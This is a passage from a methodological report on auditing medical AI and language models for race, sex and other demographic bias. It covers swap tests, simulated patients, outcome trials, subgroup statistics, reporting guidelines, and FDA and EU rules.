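
The direction of the changes is much more informative. Out of 1,000 such pairs, only the Black patient would get the painkiller in about 300, and only the white patient in about 200. Chance would almost never produce an imbalance this large.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five models on 9,346 pairs of cases built from the records of a Boston emergency department, changing the patient's sex and first name within each pair. The models rated urgency on the usual five-level scale. Young and Matthews then removed the name, age and sex from all the cases, which should make the two cases in each pair identical.

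| Model | Ratings that differ, sex and name swapped | Woman rated less urgent, for each time the man was | Ratings that differ, name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

The share of changed ratings alone can miss an effect of the patient's sex. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its rating in 12% of pairs whether or not it was given the patient's sex. But when it was given the sex, it rated the woman less urgent in about 8.2% of pairs and the man less urgent in 3.8%. Without that information, the two directions balanced. In chest pain cases, it rated the woman less urgent 91 times and the man 10 times. Nemotron-3-Super changed its ratings far more often, but mostly at random.

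Repeating an identical prompt does not show how much a model reacts to any change of wording. Gemini-3-Flash gave different ratings in only 0.4% of 499 pairs of identical prompts, but 18.5% of its ratings changed when the researchers replaced the patient's name with another associated with the same sex and race, such as Aaliyah for Keisha.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, compare each swap of the patient's group with a harmless rewording that changes about as many words. Swapping the patient's sex changed 14.9% of a model's answers to 919 medical exam questions, and rewording one sentence changed 14.1%. When they repeated an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' sex and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were significant against the rewording control, and none of the five involved sex.

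This control can be too strict because rewording sometimes changes the meaning of a medical case. The repeated study also had only 100 cases. But the method can detect bias. In a test on short biographies, changing the subject from a man to a woman made the models less likely to identify the subject as a professor and more likely to identify the subject as a nurse. If a model had been undecided between the two, the change would have lowered the probability of "professor" from 50% to about 38%.

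### The large emergency study

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published one of the largest swap tests in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an account from the New York medical school where the team works, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented. Each case had 32 versions, one with no label and 31 with a label such as the patient's race, income, housing or sexual orientation. The models gave more than 1.7 million answers to questions about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment.

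UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, even when these were not clinically necessary. The models more often recommended scans such as CT and MRI for patients labelled high-income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that recommendations for a mental health assessment rose about six- to sevenfold for some LGBTQIA+ labels.

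An increase that large is hard to explain by random variation. The team also ran 100 of the cases five times each and found no significant difference between the repetitions. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that averages can stay stable while answers about individual patients change, but the study's main findings are about averages.

Some of the labels may matter medically. For example, a doctor might reasonably keep an unhoused patient in hospital longer because the patient has nowhere to recover. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the models' answers with doctors' judgements and clinical guidelines, which did not support the differences between groups. This part of the study depended on a reference as well as on the swaps.

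### Small and null effects in 2026

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, November 2026) found almost no effect of race or sex. The study tested 17 models in 24 configurations, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The models rated patients' pain and made decisions about opioids in 56 cases, 50 of them written by a clinician for an earlier study. Each patient was an Asian, Black, Hispanic or white man or woman, identified either by a label or only by a name.

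None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man was significant after correction for the number of tests. On the clinician's cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points on a scale of 0 to 10. When the researchers corrected only for the comparisons within one configuration, six differences remained significant, all of them toward higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients.

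The evidence on opioids is weaker. The largest difference between patient groups in how often a model offered them was about 10 percentage points, and a smaller experiment in the same paper could not rule out differences of about 20 points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Across configurations, the share of answers that gave a white man the higher dose ranged from 6% to 93%.

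These findings don't contradict Omar's, because the pain study did not test housing, income or sexual orientation, and it covered pain rather than mental health or scans. It also used different models and a different task from *EQUITRIAGE*. A model could pass a swap test on pain ratings and still fail one on urgency.

The wording of the instructions can also affect the results. In *EQUITRIAGE*, telling models to ignore demographics raised the share of changed ratings from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral-Small-3.2 and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano. An auditor should therefore test the model with the settings and instructions that the hospital will use.

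### The hidden assumption

A swap test treats the model's answer for one version of a patient as the reference for the other version, which is valid only if the right answer is the same for both. Auditors already make exceptions when the right answer obviously differs. For example, Young and Matthews did not swap the sex of 22 patients with conditions such as pregnancy or prostate disease. In other cases, it is less obvious whether the right answer differs.

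#### When the same answer is wrong

Suppose two patients at home have identical notes and the same oximeter reading of 95%, but one has light skin and the other has dark skin. The oximeter and the mix of patients are the same as in the earlier invented accuracy example, where the device reads one point higher on darker skin and the true saturation is either 91% or 97%.

| Per 1,000 measurements | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
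|---|---|---|
| True value 91%, reading 95% | 13 | 17 |
| True value 97%, reading 95% | 106 | 89 |
| Risk of low oxygen when the reading is 95% | 11% | 16% |

At the same reading, the risk is about one and a half times as high for the patient with darker skin. A model that reassures both patients passes the swap test. If doctors want a blood test whenever the risk is above 15%, the better model recommends one only for the patient with darker skin, and so fails the swap test. If they want one whenever the risk is above 10%, both patients need a blood test and identical advice is correct. The auditor has to know the risks and the threshold for action before judging whether the advice should differ.

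These numbers are invented, but the problem occurs in real data. Tekwe and colleagues analysed paired readings and found hidden low oxygen, defined here as a reading of at least 90% when the true value is below 90%, in 6.6% of observations for light skin and 18.9% for dark skin. The notes in a test like this should describe skin tone rather than race.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that research has focused too much on treating groups identically, and that a fair model must sometimes recognise differences between them. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) warns that forcing identical treatment can cause serious factual errors, and notes that models have done poorly on tests of whether they recognise group differences.

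#### When a different answer is wrong

One case in the pain study is a 45-year-old with a broken thigh bone. If a model recommends a strong opioid for a white man and a weak painkiller for a Black woman with the same injury and vital signs, nothing in the case justifies the difference. At least one of the recommendations is worse than it should be, but the swap test does not show which.

Auditors can write cases in which the patient's group should not affect the answer. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) used clinician-written cases in which the patient's sex gave no information about the diagnosis. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) gave models a transcript that contained no evidence of how much pain the speaker was in, so the right response was to decline to give a score. When the researchers pressed the models for a score, the four with enough answers to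 compare showed no significant difference between Black and white speakers. But each comparison had only 18 to 46 pairs, too few to exclude a moderate effect.

Before running the test, the auditor can ask clinicians to sort the cases by whether the patient's group should affect the model's output. The clinicians' judgement then becomes the reference, and it has the same weaknesses as any other human label.

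### Other reasons a model can pass

Adding "a Black woman" to a case does not change the patient's medical history, how she describes her symptoms, or what her doctor chose to write down. A model could ignore the label and still give worse advice to real Black patients because their records contain fewer test results.

Names are a less direct cue, but relying on a single name can mislead. In the pain study, one small Google model rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher than that of a white man named Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher than that of one named Todd Walsh. An auditor who used only Greg Baker might have mistaken an effect of the name for a group effect. The paper also cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about bias.

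A model may be more careful when a prompt states the patient's race, because developers train models to be cautious about such subjects. It may also recognise a short case with a prominent race label as a test. The pain study checked whether using names would reveal a bias that labels hid, and did not find one. Its 50 older cases have been public since 2021, so models may have seen them in training.

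An auditor should include cases on which doctors might reasonably disagree, because clear-cut cases can hide differences between groups. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested eleven models on 15 pairs of emergency calls. In six pairs, the models gave the call almost exactly the same priority whatever the suspect's group. All six described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation, which left little room for judgement. In the pain study, 9 of the 17 configurations that had the clinician's cases offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so another patient could hardly be offered one more often.

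Finally, a model can treat groups equally and still give bad answers. The smallest model in the pain study gave patients with the same condition the same pain rating, regardless of race or sex. It also chose the higher opioid dose in more than 90% of its answers to the clinician's cases, although the clinician had recommended the lower dose for every case. The higher dose may sometimes be appropriate, but even if it never were, the swap test would not reveal the problem.

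### Simulated patients

An auditor who invents a patient can decide what illness the patient has, and can then measure how often the model is wrong for each group as well as whether its answers differ between groups.

In the oximeter example, the auditor sets each invented patient's true saturation, generates a reading using the error measured for that skin tone, and gives the model the reading and notes. A model that recommends help only for readings of 94% or lower makes the same recommendation for the same reading, so it passes the swap test. But the simulation shows that it misses more low-oxygen cases in patients with darker skin.

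Mount Sinai researchers used cases with fixed answers to test ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers made 16 versions of each. The tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies, according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a page from the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Race, gender and barriers to care had no statistically detectable effect, but the confidence intervals did not exclude clinically meaningful differences (TechBriefly, 2026). A swap test alone would have produced the findings about race, gender and barriers to care but missed the underestimated urgency.

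The auditor decides how the simulated groups differ, so this method can only test the effects of known differences. If the simulation leaves out the oximeter's error, for example, the test will not show the resulting gap. Written cases also tend to be more complete and better organised than most patients' descriptions of their symptoms.

People can act out the cases to make the test more realistic. In a randomised study published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios for which doctors had agreed the answers. Models that received the scenarios directly identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who described the scenarios to the same models in their own words identified one in fewer than 34.5%. An auditor could use this design to compare older and younger people, or speakers of different dialects, on the same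 case. However, the participants are not ill and may describe a symptom differently from someone who has it.

### Trials that measure patient outcomes

In an outcome trial, researchers randomly assign patients, doctors or clinics to use an AI system or continue as usual, then compare patients' outcomes. The trial includes problems that the other designs leave out, such as missing records, faulty instruments, and doctors who ignore the advice. It can show whether the system helps one patient group more than another without anyone having to say what the correct advice was.

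In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported a study of 39,849 visits to clinicians with or without an AI assistant that checked their decisions. Independent doctors who reviewed the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. Patients' own reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly. The study mainly compared clinicians with and without the assistant rather than groups of patients, and the error counts depend on the reviewers' judgement.

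Detecting a difference in benefit between two groups of equal size takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall benefit of the same size. If one group makes up only 15% of the patients, it takes about eight times as many. A trial large enough to show that a system works will therefore usually be too small to show whether it works equally well for a minority.

Unequal access to care can bias recorded outcomes, as it does diagnoses. Deaths, and tests that researchers give everybody at a fixed time, are less prone to this bias. A trial also takes months or years, and the hospital may have replaced the model by then.

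Comparing a model's answers on past cases with what later happened is quicker, but it doesn't show whether the model would answer differently if only the patient's group changed. In *EQUITRIAGE*, men and women whom DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the same urgency rating were later admitted at rates that differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Yet when only the sex and name changed, the model rated the woman less urgent than the man about twice as often as the reverse. Doctors' own biases may also have affected who was admitted.

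### Matching the design to the question

| Question | Design | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Does the stated group change the model's answer? | Swap test with repeated and reworded controls | The label or name is a fair stand-in for the group |
| Is a change in the answer a mistake? | Swap test on cases where clinicians judge the group irrelevant | The clinicians are right |
| Does the model make more mistakes for one group? | Simulated patients with a fixed true state | The simulation includes the real differences between groups, such as instrument error |
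| Does the way people describe their symptoms affect the advice? | People from each group act out the same case | They describe symptoms as real patients would |
| Does using the model improve each group's health? | Randomised trial with outcomes for each group | Each group is large enough, and the trial records outcomes equally well for all of them |

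## Interpreting and reporting the result

Even with a perfect reference, a gap in error rates does not show that a model treats one group worse. One group may have more patients whose illness is hard to recognise, and chance can produce a large gap when a group is small. An audit report has to address both possibilities as well as errors in the reference.

### How an accurate model can have unequal error rates

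*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) argues that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups whose health differs. In the invented example below, a model gives every patient the correct probability of being ill, and doctors treat anyone whose probability is above 50%.

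| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with an 80% risk | 100 | 50 |
| People with a 20% risk | 100 | 300 |
| People with no risk | 800 | 650 |
| True cases | 80 + 20 = 100 | 40 + 60 = 100 |
| Cases the model flags | 80 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 20 / 900 = 2.2% | 10 / 900 = 1.1% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |

The illness is equally common in both groups, and two people with the same risk get the same score and the same treatment. The model still misses three times as many cases in group B, because most of that group's cases have vague symptoms that justify a risk estimate of only 20%.

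A developer could equalise the sensitivities by also treating 200 of the people in group B who have a 20% risk, of whom 40 would be sick and 160 healthy. A cut-off of 50% makes sense only if treating a healthy person does as much harm as treating a sick person does good, so treating these 200 people would do four times as much harm as good. The developer could instead stop treating half of the high-risk people in group A, which would leave 40 more sick people untreated and help nobody in group B. Pfohl and colleagues did not test such corrections, but this danger follows from their argument.

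The gap is still worth reporting because 60 sick people in group B go untreated. A better test for people with vague symptoms would help them more than a different cut-off.

### Comparing similar patients

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a weighted comparison to the ordinary one. The auditor weights the whole population so that its mix of patients matches one group's, then compares the model's performance in the weighted population and in that group. In the example, 5% of group B have a high risk and 30% have a 20% risk. If the auditor weights all 2,000 people to that mix, the sensitivity is 40%, the same as in group B, so the mix of patients explains the gap. If group B's sensitivity were 25%, 15 points of the gap would remain unexplained.

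The right characteristic to match depends on how the groups differ.

| How the groups differ | What to match | When the gap should close |
|---|---|---|
| They have different symptoms, but the same symptoms mean the same risk | Symptoms | If the model does not use group membership, or is the best possible model |
| The illness is more common in one group but looks the same in both | True outcome | If the model does not use group membership |
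| The same symptoms mean different risks | The model's score | If the model gives each group its correct risk |

Matching on the score tests sufficiency. One study made these comparisons between racial and ethnic groups in US census survey data. When a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, differences in the groups' other characteristics explained much of the variation in performance. When it predicted whether people had public health insurance, they generally did not, and adding race or ethnicity as an input improved predictions for nearly every group. An auditor therefore cannot assume that an explanation for one task applies to another, even with the same data.

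A poor model can also pass a matched comparison. A model that gave everybody in the example a 10% risk would satisfy sufficiency, because 10% of each group is ill, but it would never flag anyone, so the report still has to include the ordinary comparison.

The method also assumes that the labels are unbiased. If the reference misses more cases in one group, matching on the score can show a gap in a perfectly accurate model, as in the earlier simulations by Mhasawade and colleagues. Matching on symptoms can instead hide a real gap. If doctors write down fewer symptoms for group B, its patients will look like harder cases, and errors caused by poor records will seem to come from the difficulty of the cases.

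### Small groups

A model that finds 20 of a group's 25 cases has a sensitivity of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 61% to 91%. If it finds 200 of 250, the interval narrows to 75%–84%. These are Wilson intervals, which work better than the textbook formula in small samples. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses them for sensitivity, specificity and accuracy in each subgroup.

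Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that an audit that finds no gap may only mean that a group was too small. Sensitivity depends on the number of true cases, so a group of 2,000 people with 25 cases is a small group for this purpose. An auditor can estimate the smallest gap in sensitivity that the audit would probably have detected:

**Smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √[*S* × (1 − *S*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]**

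Here *S* is the typical sensitivity and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of true cases in the two groups. The factor 2.8 gives the audit an 80% chance of finding the gap at the usual 5% significance level. If sensitivity is 80% and the groups have 400 and 40 true cases, the smallest detectable gap is about 19 percentage points. Increasing the larger group to 4,000 cases reduces it only to 18 points, while increasing the smaller group to 400 reduces it to 8.

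Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. Suppose a model rejects 80% of all applicants. If it treated a group of 13 like everybody else, it would reject all 13 about 5.5% of the time, so even a 100% rejection rate would not be significant at the 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this kind of limit for groups of different sizes.

Subgroups often become too small to test adequately when auditors combine characteristics such as race, sex and age. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a study of clinical AI, reports that 75% of the groups defined by one characteristic were large enough for an adequate test, compared with 31% for combinations of two characteristics and none for combinations of three. In simulated data with one badly served subgroup, ranking subgroups by the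 size of their gap put that subgroup first in only 11.4% of the simulations.

#### The largest gap among many groups

Many audits report the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups. This figure is too high on average, because it is calculated from the most extreme results, and some results are extreme by chance. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 80% in each of ten groups, and each group has 50 cases. The expected difference between the highest and lowest observed sensitivities is about 17 percentage points. With 500 cases per group, it is still between 5 and 6 points.

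Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in every summary measure of group differences that they examined. For the variance between groups, they could calculate its size:

**Expected variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups**

With 50 cases per group and a sensitivity of 80%, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of 5.7 points. If the ten groups' observed sensitivities have a standard deviation of 7 points, the standard deviation of their true sensitivities is about √(7² − 5.7²), or 4 points.

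Resampling the data many times, a common way to calculate a margin of error, makes the bias worse because each resample adds random variation. Lum and colleagues subtract both this added variation and the variation already present in the original data. On a standard data set for predicting income, the uncorrected measures showed significant differences between groups, but the corrected measure did not. They warn that a developer who retrains a model to remove a gap that does not exist will probably make the model less useful for every group.

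Testing many groups also produces false findings. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses the Bonferroni correction, which would lower the threshold for each of these 20 comparisons to 0.25%. The correction also makes real gaps harder to detect, especially in the smallest groups.

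*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends describing a group as unresolved when it is too small to test. The auditor can collect more data or pool related groups. If there are other reasons to suspect harm, the auditor can examine how the system makes its decisions, what information it uses and how that information relates to group membership. For example, if a model uses pulse oximeter readings, there is reason for concern about patients with dark skin even if the audit includes only ten of them.

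### What to report

Suppose a hospital audits a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays of people who have fallen. The audit compares 2,000 patients under 65 with 2,000 who are 65 or older. Radiologists' reports record 200 fractures in each group, and the model flags 180 of the 200 in each, so the observed sensitivity is 90% in both.

Some fractures do not show on an X-ray. The auditor therefore arranges MRI scans, which show almost all fractures, for a random 600 of the 1,800 patients in each group whose reports recorded no fracture. The scans show two fractures in the younger group, one of which the model flagged, and 20 in the older group, five of which it flagged. Each scanned patient represents three patients with no reported fracture, so the model's estimated sensitivity is 183 out of 206 (89%) in younger patients and 195 out of 260 (75%) in older patients.

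The hospital also asks specialists to reread every X-ray. They find four more fractures in the younger group, two of which the model flagged, and 30 more in the older group, six of which it flagged.

| What to report | Why | In the invented audit |
|---|---|---|
| The construct | Readers need to know what counts as a missed case | A hip fracture, whether or not it shows on an X-ray |
| The reference and its error in each group | Unequal errors can hide or create a gap | Radiologists' reports miss about 3% of fractures in younger patients and 23% in older ones |
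| Who had no reference | These people may differ from the rest | 10 younger and 60 older patients in the sample could not have an MRI scan |
| The gap under each plausible reference | The conclusion may depend on the choice | Original reports: 0 points. Second reading: 8 points. MRI: 14 points |
| The confidence interval and the smallest detectable gap | Readers can judge the role of chance | About 5 to 23 points for the MRI result, and 13 points |
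| The gap between similar cases | It helps to identify the remedy | 5 points after matching on how visible the fractures are |
| Bounds | The data cannot settle everything | 13 to 16 points, if hidden fractures among patients who could not be scanned were between zero and three times as common as among scanned patients |
| The reference error that would overturn the finding | Readers can decide whether such an error is plausible | 14 of the 15 fractures that MRI found and the model missed in older patients would have to be false |

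The smallest detectable gap is larger than the formula gives (about 10 points) because the auditor scanned only a third of the patients. The 5-point gap between similar cases is too small for the audit to resolve. Most of the 14 points come from fractures that are hard to see and more common in older patients. The hospital could therefore consider offering an MRI scan to older patients who are still in pain after a normal X-ray.

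The original finding of equal sensitivity was much less secure than the MRI result. If the model had missed twelve hidden fractures in older patients, its sensitivity in that group would have dropped to 85%. The auditor could have calculated this before scanning and used it to decide whether the scans were worth the cost.

### What guidelines and regulators ask for

None of the documents below requires a developer to measure the reference's error in each group and show how that error affects the performance gap between groups. The voluntary STANDING Together recommendations come closest.

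#### Reporting guidelines

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) lists the minimum that such studies should report. Under the STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist, researchers should describe the reference in enough detail for others to repeat it, justify the choice if alternatives exist, and report cut-offs, missing results and who labelled the data. No item covers how often the reference is wrong, or for whom, although researchers could mention this among the study's limitations.

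The checklist requires details of bias and fairness assessments only "if undertaken", so a study with no subgroup audit can still comply. One research team published its completed checklist with that item left blank.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes the 29 STANDING Together recommendations for health data sets. People who create a data set should report known or possible differences in measurement uncertainty between groups, as with pulse oximeters. They should also identify labels at high risk of bias, including proxies such as the cost of care. People who use the data should report a model's performance for each group, with its uncertainty, and say whether the data's limitations differ between groups.

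These recommendations cover the construct, the reference and missing data, but an auditor could follow them by describing possible bias, without measuring it or recalculating the gap under a better reference. Alderman and colleagues also ask developers to report any attempt to change performance across groups, but they do not endorse such methods, because researchers are still studying whether they are valid.

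#### The FDA

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices calls for more detail about the reference than STARD-AI does. It defines a reference standard as the "best available representative truth" about a patient's condition. It recommends that companies explain how they established the reference standard, how uncertain it is, and how they handled unclear or missing reference results. If clinicians provided the reference, companies should also report the clinicians' qualifications, what information they saw, and how much they disagreed.

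Elsewhere, the draft calls for the device's performance in important subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age, race and ethnicity, and for confidence intervals on all performance estimates. But its list of information about the reference standard does not include the standard's uncertainty in each subgroup. In the hip fracture example, a company could report equal sensitivity in both age groups and a single overall error rate for the radiologists, which would hide the reason to doubt the result.

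The draft is not binding. According to Taylor, the FDA's top priorities for fiscal year 2027 include finalising it and drafting advice on generative AI.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, sets no expectations for evidence. The law firm Covington (2026) reads it as a sign that the FDA does not intend to create a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. According to DHInsights, the paper suggests that developers might compare a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. The clinicians would then be the reference, so a device that shared their mistakes would pass, just as Med-PaLM 2 passed with most of its raters on race-based kidney calculators.

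#### Anti-discrimination law and the European Union

In 2024, the US health department issued a rule on clinical decision tools under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. From May 2025, the rule required hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This duty depends on a tool's inputs, so it does not require evidence about the reference. It would apply to a kidney equation with a race multiplier, but not to the care-management algorithm that predicted cost, because race was not one of its inputs. The general ban on discrimination would still cover that algorithm's use.

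The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to addressing what a label stands for. Developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, must state what they assume their data measure and examine training and test data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination. A developer who took these duties seriously would have to consider whether cost is a fair measure of illness, but the Act does not specify how to measure a reference's error or require a separate figure for each group.
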